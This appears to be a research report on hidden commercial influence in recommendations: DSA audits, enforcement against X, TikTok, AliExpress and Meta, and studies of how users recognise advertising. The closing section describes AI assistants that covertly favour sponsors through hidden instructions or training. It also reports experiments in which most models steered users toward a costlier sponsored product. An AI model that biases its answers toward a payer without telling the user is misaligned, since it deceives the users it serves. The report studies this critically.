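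Even a complete list of signals would be of limited use if it didn't show which ones matter most. Article 27 requires platforms to give the reasons for the criteria's relative importance, but Fabbri points out that Instagram gives neither the weights nor the reasons, and he has the same reservation about TikTok. If commission were one of 442 signals listed without weights, a reader couldn't tell whether it decided the top result or hardly mattered.

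The explanations can also be hard to find. Reviglio and Fabbri noted in 2024 that Instagram and TikTok put them on separate pages linked from their terms and conditions, although Article 27 requires them to be in the terms themselves. That may be a breach, but a link probably makes little difference to someone who wants the information. Facebook's page on how it selects notifications was a worse failure, because it appeared blank until an update on 24 March 2025.

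### Why TikTok failed and Instagram passed

TikTok received a negative verdict because KPMG read the law more strictly than EY did, not because TikTok's app was obviously worse. Both TikTok and Instagram let people filter out posts containing certain words. KPMG decided that such a filter only shrinks the pool of videos and doesn't let the user influence the main parameters, so it did not count as an option under Article 27. KPMG also excluded general settings and feeds without profiling. EY approved Instagram's controls, which Fabbri found to be only marginally different from TikTok's.

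KPMG's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 27, which refers to options to "modify or influence" the main parameters. TikTok replied that it would finish assessing its systems and strengthen its controls where necessary, but it did not say what users would be able to do differently. It used the same sentence throughout its response to the audit.

Neither auditor's method was well suited to finding hidden payment. According to Fabbri, both relied mostly on walkthroughs, in which someone goes through the app and compares it with the platform's documents. A walkthrough can reveal a missing button but not a ranking bonus for sellers who pay more commission, because the app would look the same with or without the bonus.

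Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Fabbri cites Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, who warn that if auditors apply different standards, platforms may pick those with the easiest standards. EU rules let a firm do a platform's financial audits alongside DSA work, so the firm may also want to keep the platform as a financial audit client. None of this shows that EY was lenient for business reasons, but without an official standard, it's difficult to distinguish leniency from an honest difference of interpretation.

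### Eight audits of influencer labels

Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to provide a tool for declaring promotional posts. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared the first audits of these tools on eight platforms. All eight passed, four with comments.

| Platform | Auditor | How creators disclose | What stands out about the audit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | "Paid Partnership" tag | Used a sample of unstated size; checked translations of the label | Positive with comments |
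| Instagram | EY | "Paid Partnership" tag | Used a sample of unstated size; checked translations of the label | Positive |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | "Brand Partnership" tag | Used a single video showing how to reach the tag | Positive |
| Pinterest | EY | "Paid partnership" label | Described advertisers' labels and did not mention the creators' one | Positive |
| Snapchat | EY | "Paid Partnership" tag | Looked for the tag on both iPhone and Android | Positive |
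| TikTok | KPMG | "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content" tag | Could not get adequate evidence about some IT controls, so did other checks | Positive with comments |
| X | FTI Consulting | Hashtags such as "#ad" | Considered whether hashtags were enough and whether X could detect undeclared promotions | Positive with comments |
| YouTube | EY | "Includes paid promotion" tag | Found that the tool worked differently on the website and in the mobile app | Positive with comments |

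Auditors asked managers or other responsible staff how the system worked in all eight audits, the only step common to all of them. At the seven platforms with a tagging tool, every auditor checked that creators could reach it, but only five checked whether the tag was visible on the interface. Five inspected the tool's code. Four of the eight audits referred to the platform's policy on what creators must declare.

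The Pinterest audit is the oddest because it omits the platform's label for creators' posts, which are the subject of Article 26(2). EY reported that Pinterest automatically adds "Promoted by" or "Sponsored by" to commercial content, but that describes formal advertisements. Pinterest's help pages tell creators to use a "paid partnership" label, which EY may have considered irrelevant or missed.

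No auditor set a threshold for compliance, such as how many taps a creator may need to reach the tool or how large the label must be. Snapchat's audit used the platform's own definition of an "unambiguous" label, one "leaving no room for multiple interpretations", but that definition includes no method for testing a label.

A positive verdict also does not show how many creators use the tool. If creators labeled 900 of every 1,000 paid posts on one platform and 50 of every 1,000 on another, both platforms could pass, because none of the tests that Annabell lists measures the share of paid posts that are labeled. This is partly because the law requires a working tool rather than a particular result. TikTok could therefore pass in 2024 even though the later audit of its feed found that creators rarely used the label.

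The design of disclosure tags may still affect how many creators disclose. Annabell argues that a tag containing the word "paid" may put off creators who received a free product or a trip, although consumer law also requires disclosure in those cases. She proposes that auditors compare each platform's policy with consumer law instead of accepting the platform's own definition of a commercial post.

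The auditors' comments led to some changes. YouTube agreed to let creators declare commercial content in ordinary videos while uploading them in its app, and Facebook promised a central record of every place where branded posts can appear. FTI recommended that X add a proper "Commercial Content" tag, but X refused, pointing out that the auditor had already found it compliant. FTI also criticised X for relying on users to report undeclared promotions. Annabell thinks this criticism misreads Article 26(2), which doesn't require platforms to look for such promotions.

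### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X's advertisement archive was unreliable and lacked information that Article 39 requires. X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Its blue checkmark deceived users because anyone could buy it, but people took it to mean that X had verified the account.

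The archive finding is the most relevant to commercial influence, because outsiders can't study who pays for advertisements if the archive is incomplete or barely works. The checkmark finding is closer to hidden paid ranking, because users misunderstood what subscribers had paid for. X's 2023 code also gave paying subscribers' posts a higher score, but none of the three breaches concerns that advantage.

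X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for its ad archive and data access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X promises to improve the archive's search features and response times, publish more information about each advertisement and let researchers' software query the archive directly. It must also give eligible researchers free access to public data.

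The board of national DSA regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The archive may therefore not work properly until January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation.

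Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each appealed against the decision at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. According to Bitdefender, X blamed the decision on "an incomplete and superficial investigation", procedural errors and a "tortured interpretation" of the DSA. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission replied that it had solid evidence and was ready to defend the fine.

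### Commitments from TikTok and AliExpress

A platform can also end a DSA investigation by promising changes, which the Commission can make legally binding. TikTok did this over its own advertisement archive. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the archive lacked required details, such as the content of advertisements and whom they targeted. On 5 December 2025, the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments without imposing a fine.

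TikTok agreed to show each advertisement as it appears in the feed, including any links in it, and to update the archive within 24 hours. It also agreed to publish the targeting criteria advertisers choose, give overall figures on the people reached, and add search filters. The deadlines ranged from two to twelve months. These changes should make formal advertisements much easier to study.

The online marketplace AliExpress made broader commitments, which became binding in June 2025. They cover the transparency of its advertising and recommender systems, researchers' access to data, and checks on sellers. They also cover its affiliate programme, which pays people commission for bringing in buyers, because some of them had promoted illegal products through hidden links. The Commission continued a separate part of the case, on whether AliExpress did enough to assess and reduce the risk of illegal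 products.

Commitments can bring changes sooner than a contested decision, and breaking them can lead to a fine. But the Commission doesn't have to rule on what the law requires when it accepts commitments, so other marketplaces learn little from the AliExpress settlement about whether Article 27 obliges them to mention commission.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The clearest ruling on Article 27 came from a national court. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a profiled feed after they had chosen a chronological one. The apps switched back when a user closed them or even just moved to another section.

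On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. Fabbri describes the judgment as the first legally binding interpretation of Article 27(3), which requires an easily accessible way to choose between feeds. The article doesn't explicitly require that a choice last, but the judges reasoned that users who move to another section have not decided to undo their choice. They also reasoned that making users choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy, and found that it conflicts with the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

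The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach on the pages where it had been hard to find. The judges cited the comments sections as a model, where users can tap "For you" or "Latest".

Meta argued that the order should last only until the Dutch election on 29 October, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have meant Meta never had to comply. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment and six days after an extended deadline. Technical problems delayed them until as late as mid-March for around 4% of users.

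Meta also said that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally wrong, because private parties can also enforce the DSA. Meta's argument does raise a practical concern, since courts in different countries could order different designs. But Bits of Freedom got its court decision in about a week and a half, while the Commission took two years to decide the X case.

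Meta appealed, but a day before the hearing it dropped all but its procedural objections, which mainly concerned whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), published by Bits of Freedom in August 2026, describes how the group spent months using Meta's platforms to check whether the company was complying.

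The ruling makes it much easier for users in the Netherlands to keep profiling out of their feeds. But the judges did not consider what Meta must say about its main parameters, so the ruling leaves open whether Article 27 requires platforms to disclose paid ranking.

### Harmful feeds rather than hidden payment

The Commission has shown more interest in how recommender systems affect people's health and elections than in who pays for placement. In October 2024 it formally asked YouTube for information about the parameters of its recommender systems and, Fabbri reports, about how they amplified risks to elections, mental well-being and minors. Such a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach, and Fabbri criticises the lack of openness about how it decides to open proceedings.

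The Commission's most recent findings on a feed follow the same pattern. On 6 November 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because of "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos on topics such as sadness or body image get more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced this risk. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

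The findings concern harmful repetition, whether or not anyone paid for the videos. A more varied feed might incidentally show a teenager fewer make-up promotions in a row, but it wouldn't tell her which were paid. The Commission's July findings against Meta likewise concern design that encourages addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports.

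The closest case to hidden payments to creators concerns politics. Before Romania's presidential election in November 2024, a campaign paid small influencers on TikTok to ask viewers to describe an ideal president, while listing qualities associated with the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. Many of the posts carried no disclosure, according to Annabell. That December, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over its handling of paid political content. The Commission relied on TikTok's duty to reduce risks to elections. Undisclosed ads for products such as face serum work in much the same way, but they would be much harder to present as a threat to society.

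Meta must also make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (3 December 2026). That could help viewers report ordinary hidden advertising too, at least in the few cases where they have evidence of payment.

### Why enforcement is slow

A regulator with limited staff can reasonably set priorities, and harm to children is an obvious one. But this doesn't explain why the Commission has given so little guidance on Article 27, since guidance would take far less work than an investigation. Fabbri considers whether pressure from the Trump administration has made the Commission cautious, but doubts that this is the whole explanation because the Commission has fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. The fine on X is a further reason for doubt.

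Fabbri also suggests that the Commission lacks the technical knowledge to write detailed rules. In August 2025 the Commission's DSA team invited bids for research modelling how users and recommender systems affect each other, which suggests that it wanted more evidence before telling platforms what to build. The first guidelines on recommender system design covered the protection of minors. The data protection authorities' guidelines of September 2026 filled some of the remaining gaps, but not the one on payment.

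Legal challenges cause further delay and uncertainty. Amazon went to the General Court over the duties to offer a feed without profiling and to keep an advertisement archive, and lost in November 2025. X's appeal may take years, and until it is resolved other platforms can argue that the Commission's interpretation of the archive rules is unsettled.

Outside researchers could supply evidence of hidden payments, but the DSA's procedure for getting internal data is difficult to use. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues point out in *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) that researchers must specify the data they need without knowing what a platform holds. Someone who suspects that commission affects a feed might ask for a "commission" variable when the platform records expected profit instead.

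The application goes to a national regulator, which turns it into a formal request to the platform. Mediation may follow if the platform wants changes. Goanta and colleagues expect most applications to go to the regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most of the very large platforms have their EU headquarters, and warn that the number of cases could overwhelm those regulators.

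## What do people do when they notice or suspect commercial influence?

Most people do very little. Many miss the label on a paid post or don't understand it, and those who recognise an advertisement usually give it slightly less attention and sometimes trust it less. Without a label, people suspect genuine reviews about as often as hidden advertisements. Those who react usually scroll on or stop following a creator, which does the platform little harm.

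### How recognising persuasion changes a message

Most research on the subject starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as a kind of literacy in common marketing tactics.

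Suppose a presenter says that a face serum cleared her skin in a week. A viewer who takes her for an ordinary customer treats this as information about the serum. If the viewer then notices the words "Paid partnership", they see it as a claim that a company paid for. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Noticing the influence can also alter what people think of the persuader. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, expected readers to think less of a newspaper after discovering that what looked like a news article was an advertisement.

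People can cope with persuasion by resisting it or by going along with it for their own reasons. A viewer watching a video that promotes a serum might doubt the claim and scroll on, or she might use the presenter's discount code because she wanted a serum anyway. But she can only cope in these ways if she recognises the persuasion, which is harder when the format is new to her.

### Whether people see and understand labels

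Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested labels on advertisements that looked like online news articles. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, their first experiment used twelve versions of an article with different label wordings and positions. Only 17 of the 242 participants (7%) identified the article as advertising.

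Readers were seven times more likely to recognize the content as advertising if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used a phrase such as "brand voice" or "presented by". If the two groups were equal in size, roughly 15 out of 121 readers recognized it with the clearer labels, compared with 2 out of 121 with the vaguer ones. Almost nine in ten readers would then have missed it even with the clearer wording.

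In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. They found that 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. Yet only 17% of readers recognised the article as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without understanding what it meant.

Later studies of news articles also found that few readers recognised advertising. When Amazeen and Muddiman repeated the research in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, recognition was again low, though warning readers beforehand raised it. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment with 800 US adults, fewer than one in ten recognised the advertisement. Inattention probably explains part of this. When the article appeared on a page from the news site Vox, only 27% of readers could later pick Vox from a list of five publishers, and people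 who forget where they read something may well forget its label too.

People are better at recognising advertising in social media posts, at least when they are asked to look for it. The ASA's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports a UK test in which 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 looked at imitation Instagram and TikTok feeds. Each person saw four of eight real influencer advertisements, mixed with brands' own advertisements, unpaid reviews and other posts. They marked each post as "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" or "not an ad". The researchers randomly varied the label on each influencer advertisement and sometimes left it off.

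On average, 54% of people were sure that an influencer advertisement was an advertisement, compared with 74% for brands' own advertisements. The next table compares posts carrying each label with the same posts without a label.

| Label | Platform | Sure it was an ad | Same posts, no label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AD" at the start of the caption | Both | 57% | 49% | +8 |
| "Paid partnership" | Both | 57% | 49% | +8 |
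| Tag with the brand's name | Both | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| "#ad" within the caption | Both | 55% | 49% | +6 |
| "#thanks" | Both | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| "#gifted" | Both | 48% | 49% | −1 |
| "Commission paid" | TikTok | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Joint post by brand and influencer | Instagram | 44% | 38% | +6 |

"Commission paid" did no better than "AD" or "Paid partnership" once the comparison allows for how easy the posts were to recognise without a label. Its 70% was well above the figure for any other label, but it appeared only on the four TikTok posts, which were easier to recognise. The joint post looks like the worst label because it appeared only on the harder Instagram posts.

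Even the best labels raised recognition of advertisements by only about 8 percentage points on average, though the effect varied from post to post. In one TikTok video, the presenter kept naming a hair-care brand and waving its products at the camera. About 82% of people were sure it was an advertisement without any label, and none of the labels made a significant difference. An Instagram post of a woman wearing Gap clothes on her travels was much less obviously an advertisement, and the label "Paid partnership" raised recognition from 29% to 46%.

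People also cared more about a label's position than the test results would justify. In the ASA's survey, 79% wanted labels up front, with no extra clicks, but "AD" at the start of the caption did only 2 points better than "#ad" further along. The test included only labels that were visible without a click, and a label hidden behind "more" would probably do worse.

The wording of a disclosure strongly affects whether people understand it. Mathur and colleagues, who found that creators rarely disclose affiliate links, also tested three kinds of disclosure by showing 1,791 Americans a sentence and asking what it meant. About 95% understood an explanation that the creator earns a commission on sales, and about 85% understood a request to support the channel by shopping through its links. Only 65% understood "Affiliate links may be present" from a YouTube video, and 50% understood "Affiliate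 link" from a Pinterest post.

But people have to notice the disclosure first. On Pinterest, the full explanation raised the share who thought the creator probably had a relationship with the seller from about 60% to nearly 75%. On YouTube, no disclosure had a detectable effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people missed the disclosures in the longer text, since descriptions of videos with affiliate links had a median length of 14 lines, compared with one on Pinterest. Participants also saw a picture of the description, while many YouTube viewers would never open it.

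### What recognition does to trust

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* combines the results of 61 papers. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and the source, and made the message seem less credible. This is roughly what the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

A larger review, *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), covers only influencers and combines 1,531 results from 251 papers. It found "no significant effects for sponsorship disclosure", according to MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads*. An average close to zero can hide both positive and negative effects, and MediaCat adds that disclosure had a more positive effect for some products than for others. Followers may also expect influencers to have sponsors, whereas someone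 reading a news article probably doesn't expect a bank to have paid for it.

Disclosure can change what people think of an endorsement without putting them off the product. In Mathur and colleagues' Pinterest experiment, about 75% of people who saw no disclosure thought the creator moderately or strongly favoured the product. This fell to about 50% among those who saw the full explanation, but their own impression of the product was no worse. That is close to ideal for a disclosure, because people discounted the praise and still judged the product for themselves.

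Recognising an advertisement can also damage trust in its publisher. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that people who recognised that the article was an advertisement thought less of the publisher and of advertising in general. Amazeen and Muddiman found that online-only publishers suffered more than established ones, whose reputations may have protected them.

The comparison in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment depends on fewer than 80 people who recognised the advertisement. The researchers assigned labels at random but couldn't control who recognised the advertisement, and people who already distrust the media may be better at spotting advertising. The result also may not apply to TikTok or Instagram. A newspaper sells sponsored articles itself, but a platform earns nothing from a brand's private deal with a creator, so viewers may blame only the creator.

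Creators can lose trust by taking a sponsor's money or by disclosing that they took it, and these two effects are easy to confuse. African Marketing Confederation's *Harvard study reveals hidden costs of sponsored content for influencers* (2025) describes research on thousands of YouTube videos by leading beauty and style creators, which found that the creators' subscriber counts fell measurably after sponsored videos. This evidence is useful because it records what people did rather than what they said. But the research compares sponsored videos with other videos, so it can't show that the label drove subscribers away. They may have disliked a dull sales pitch instead.

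MediaCat's *Study: Ads erode creator influence* describes a survey of 303 US Instagram users, which found that commercial posts weaken followers' relationship with a creator but that transparency can neutralise this effect. A single survey can't easily show whether openness improves the relationship or the reverse, since followers who already like a creator may be more inclined to call that creator open.

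Retail Gazette's *Influencers should clearly state when content is advertising, says ASA research* (2026) reports that industry research by the Influencer Marketing Trade Body and the analytics company HypeAuditor found no link between labels such as "#ad" and lower engagement. A spokesperson suggested that viewers see disclosure as a sign of credibility, particularly when the creator has more than 500,000 followers.

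A trade body has an obvious interest in this result, and engagement is a poor measure of trust because angry comments also count. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that undisclosed advertisements on Instagram drew more engagement in some countries. Labels probably reduce trust in some settings, but there is little evidence that a creator who uses one will lose most of her audience.

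### Suspicion without a label

People often suspect payment when nobody has disclosed any. In the Pinterest experiment, about 60% of those who saw no disclosure still thought the creator probably had a relationship with the seller.

People rely on cues in the post itself. For *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), researchers in Germany had 152 mostly young Instagram users scroll through an imitation feed, then asked them about what they had looked at. Participants made 178 mentions of how clearly the picture displayed a product, almost twice as many as the 95 mentions of the "Sponsored" label. They also mentioned brand logos used as profile pictures (81 times) and buttons such as "Shop now" (77 times). Some treated a polished picture as a warning sign. One said that if a post looked too perfect, "I just assume it's an ad and ignore it".

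These cues are unreliable because people who like a product also show, name and praise it. In the ASA's test, 51% of people were sure that an unpaid review was an advertisement, compared with 49% for an unlabelled influencer advertisement and 40% for a BBC News post.

Suppose a feed contains 20 unlabelled advertisements and 80 genuine reviews. At the ASA's rates, a user would be sure that about 10 of the advertisements and 41 of the reviews were advertising. Only about 10 of these 51 judgements would be right, or 20%, which is no better than picking posts at random. The ASA used only four reviews, at least one of which focused on products and brands, and it asked people to look for advertising. Ordinary users are probably less suspicious, but nothing in the test suggests that they would be more accurate.

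Other people's hidden advertising therefore harms honest reviewers too. If a creator buys a serum herself and recommends it, half her viewers may assume that its maker paid her.

In *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations* (2015), Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat tested warnings about biased recommendations in online shops. A simple warning helped people detect biased recommendations but also led them to suspect more unbiased ones. When the warning included advice on how to check for bias, people detected more biased recommendations and wrongly suspected fewer unbiased ones.

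Such advice is easier to give for products like rice cookers, whose size and price a shopper can compare with what she asked for, than for songs, because a listener can hardly check whether a song deserved its place in a mix.

People's own theories about how feeds work, which researchers call folk theories, affect whom they suspect. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 study, 25 of them didn't know that software selected the posts in their feed. Some had assumed that friends were hiding posts from them. Similarly, someone who stops hearing a favourite band in a music app might conclude that the band has stopped releasing songs, when other bands have paid to move ahead of it. People can also suspect platforms of doing more than they do, and the belief that phones secretly listen to conversations may be an example.

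### What people do next

People probably scroll past advertisements most often, but the measured difference in viewing time between sponsored and organic posts is small. In *Blending in or standing out?*, participants spent an average of 7.5 seconds on a sponsored post and 7.8 seconds on an organic one. Their eyes stopped 5.0 times on the sponsored post and 6.5 times on the organic one, so they seem to have explored the sponsored post less.

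The researchers conclude that people disengage faster if they notice the label or the "Shop now" button early. Of their 128 statistical tests of this idea, 24 gave a significant result, when chance alone would produce about six, so the pattern seems real but inconsistent. Its cause is unclear, because people may look at the label when the picture has already failed to interest them. Sometimes an early look at the label or button coincided with more attention to part of the post, usually the account's name, perhaps because people wanted to know who was behind the post.

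Recognising an advertisement doesn't always put people off. One participant said, "If I like something, I do not care if it's an ad". Another deliberately liked advertisements to get more offers. This is sensible because recommender systems learn from likes, but it also gives the platform more commercial information about the user. Users can signal the opposite by hiding an advertisement, but they have no comparable way to object to a commission that raises a product's organic rank.

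Some people check elsewhere before they buy, or at least re-sort the list, as most Danish consumers said they did on hotel sites. But the posts people check may also be commercial. *Influencer Survey Results 2025* (2025), from Ireland's advertising regulator, also called the ASA, reports that 58% of consumers there said they looked at influencers' posts before making shopping decisions, and 23% said they trusted influencers' posts more than a brand's own advertisements.

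These survey answers warrant some caution because people misjudge their own habits and abilities. In the UK test, 52% said that influencer advertisements were as easy to recognise as those directly from a brand, but when participants had to identify the advertisements, recognition of the two types differed by 20 percentage points.

Changing settings takes more effort, and the platform can reverse the change, as Meta did before the Dutch courts intervened. Even a setting that works may not address a suspicion of commercial influence, since a feed without profiling can still contain paid ranking. Complaining is even harder without evidence of payment.

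The fall in YouTube subscribers suggests that some people also leave creators who take sponsorship, but leaving YouTube itself is much harder. A viewer who unsubscribes from a make-up channel may keep watching other videos and YouTube's own advertisements.

### Why suspicion puts little pressure on platforms

A company has reason to fear its users' suspicion if they can confirm it and go elsewhere, but users of a feed can seldom confirm it. A viewer who suspects a creator can look for a sales pitch or a discount code, whereas a commission that raises a rice cooker in the ranking leaves no such sign. Persuasion knowledge is of little help there because users have no visible tactic to recognise.

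A platform would also find it hard to profit from being honest. Suppose one music app gave up paid ranking while its rivals kept it. The app would lose the income immediately, but listeners would hear only a slightly different mix of songs and couldn't confirm the reason. If they suspected all music apps equally, the honest one would gain nothing. An audit that users trusted could change this, but users can't carry one out themselves.

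Users who leave a social network may lose contact with friends and followers, and a new service will have no record of what they like. The listener who sued Spotify kept using it so that she could keep her playlists.

Many people also seem to have given up. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed Americans about how marketers use their data. They classed 58% as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. The survey was about data rather than paid placement, but people who feel powerless over their data have little reason to feel they have more power over paid placement.

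Others don't mind, as the Consumers Union poll on paid search results suggested. Two to six months after learning how the software worked, most of the Facebook users Eslami and colleagues interviewed were about as satisfied with their feeds as before.

Continued use of a feed is weak evidence that people accept commercial influence, because resigned and contented users both keep scrolling and are hard to tell apart in a platform's records. A better test would be to offer users a feed without paid ranking that is free, just as easy to use and equally prominent, then count how many choose it and stay.

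### Children and teenagers

Recognising an advertisement may not be enough for younger users to resist it. Solarova and colleagues review research showing that minors can usually tell that an advertisement is selling a product, but often miss that it is meant to change how they think and behave. To resist it, they have to evaluate it deliberately, which relies on parts of the brain that are still developing. They tend to respond emotionally instead, so a teenager who enjoys an advertisement may transfer that feeling to the brand. Targeting can strengthen this effect, because teenagers like advertisements that match their interests and don't recognise the match as a marketing technique.

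A bond with an influencer can also make a disclosure less effective. Many teenagers come to see an influencer as something like a friend, although the influencer doesn't know them. According to research that Solarova and colleagues cite, a disclosure can help these teenagers recognise advertising, but those with a strong bond don't become more critical of it.

In the ASA's interviews, a girl aged 13 to 17 said that when an influencer she knew posted an advertisement, she would look into the product more because she trusted the influencer. The ASA suggests that younger users care less about whether someone is selling to them than whether they trust that person's opinion.

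The ASA's survey gives only limited support to the idea that this is specific to young people. Among people aged 13 to 24, 43% trusted influencers to promote only brands they really believed in, the same share as among those aged 25 to 44, compared with 23% of those aged 45 to 64. Trust in influencers therefore seems to differ between people under 45 and older people, rather than between teenagers and adults. The evidence that minors find it harder to act on what they recognise is a stronger reason to treat them separately.

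Most of the promotions that the simulated minors saw in the TikTok audit had no label. A label on a serum video would help a real 16-year-old see that someone had paid for the praise, but she might still believe it if she felt close to the presenter.

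## What changes when an AI assistant makes the recommendation?

An AI assistant can present its recommendations in a single written answer, so a payment can change the wording as well as the order. OpenAI shows labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and promises that they don't affect the answers. In experiments, most models favoured sponsored products when told to, and people often didn't notice advertising inside an answer. The EU has few rules designed for assistants, but under a proposal from November 2026, software that buys things would have to disclose payments from sellers.

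### One answer instead of separate items

Suppose Anna wants a rice cooker for under €100. A shopping feed would show her cookers A, B and C as separate items, and the shop could label any that a seller had paid to promote. An assistant might instead write, "A is the best value. B costs more but cooks brown rice better." If B's seller had paid, the assistant might write, "B is the best choice if you like brown rice. A is a cheaper alternative."

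The company could defend every word of the second answer, but the payment has changed which cooker comes first and made A sound second-rate. It may also be why neither sentence mentions C. If B's name had a "Sponsored" label beside it, Anna would know that its seller had paid, but not how the payment had affected what she read about A and C.

An AI assistant can also give different answers to the same question by chance. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations by chatbots, compares each trial to a new roll of the dice. An auditor therefore learns very little from a single answer, and might have to ask about rice cookers 100 times with the payment in effect and 100 times without it, then compare how often B came first.

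### Three ways to add advertising

The simplest design keeps the advertisement outside the assistant's answer. One system writes the answer and another selects the advertisement, so a label can describe the arrangement as well as it does in a feed.

A company can also put a sponsored item inside the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on how people rate such answers, describes a program called PILA that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content, without changing the model that wrote it. A label could mark the sponsored content, but that content may also change how a reader understands the rest of the answer.

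In the third design, the model itself favours the sponsor. The company running a chatbot can give the model instructions that users normally don't see, such as "Mention cooker B first where reasonable". It could also reward the model during training for answers that lead to sales for sellers who pay the company. A regulator could ask to see a written instruction, but a preference learned in training is harder to find because it exists only in the model's numerical settings. The regulator would need to examine the training records or put many test questions to the model.

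### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses the first design. Its *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT") announced a US trial on 9 February 2026 for adults on the free version and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no advertisements. In OpenAI's example, someone planning a shared meal gets ordinary advice, followed by a labelled listing for an enchilada kit.

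OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI says it shows no advertisements to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

ChatGPT's advertising programme has grown quickly. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, reported the European launch in August. At the end of that month, annualised advertising revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 89.

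OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and says this will always be true. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* quotes a further assurance that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" responses. OpenAI also says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, but this is a weaker guarantee, because a separate system can still rewrite the chat model's answers, as PILA does.

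Users can see the label on an advertisement, but they can't check the promise that payment doesn't affect the assistant's other answers. Researchers could partly test this promise by comparing accounts with and without advertisements, because people on the free version can turn advertisements off in return for fewer daily messages. If the assistant mentioned advertisers' products more often to accounts with advertisements, payment would be a likely cause. Finding no difference would be less informative, since a payment could change the answers for everyone. Researchers would therefore also need to compare answers before and after a company began advertising, and track similar companies that didn't advertise to account for changes in the model.

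Advertising could influence an AI assistant's answers even if advertisers had no control over them. A company that shows advertisements in its assistant earns more when conversations turn to things people can buy, much as a feed's operator earns more from organic items that suit the advertisements around them. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which would prevent this influence if it does so strictly.

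Commercial data can also reach an assistant when no one has paid for a recommendation. For example, under Meta's new policy on data from other businesses, Anna's tent purchase could affect what Meta's assistant tells her about camping.

### Whether models comply and people notice

*Just Ask for a Table* repeats part of an earlier study of 23 leading models. When the chatbot's operator gently steered them towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, most of those models recommended it. The newer paper tested ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. Its central estimate was within four percentage points of the original study's.

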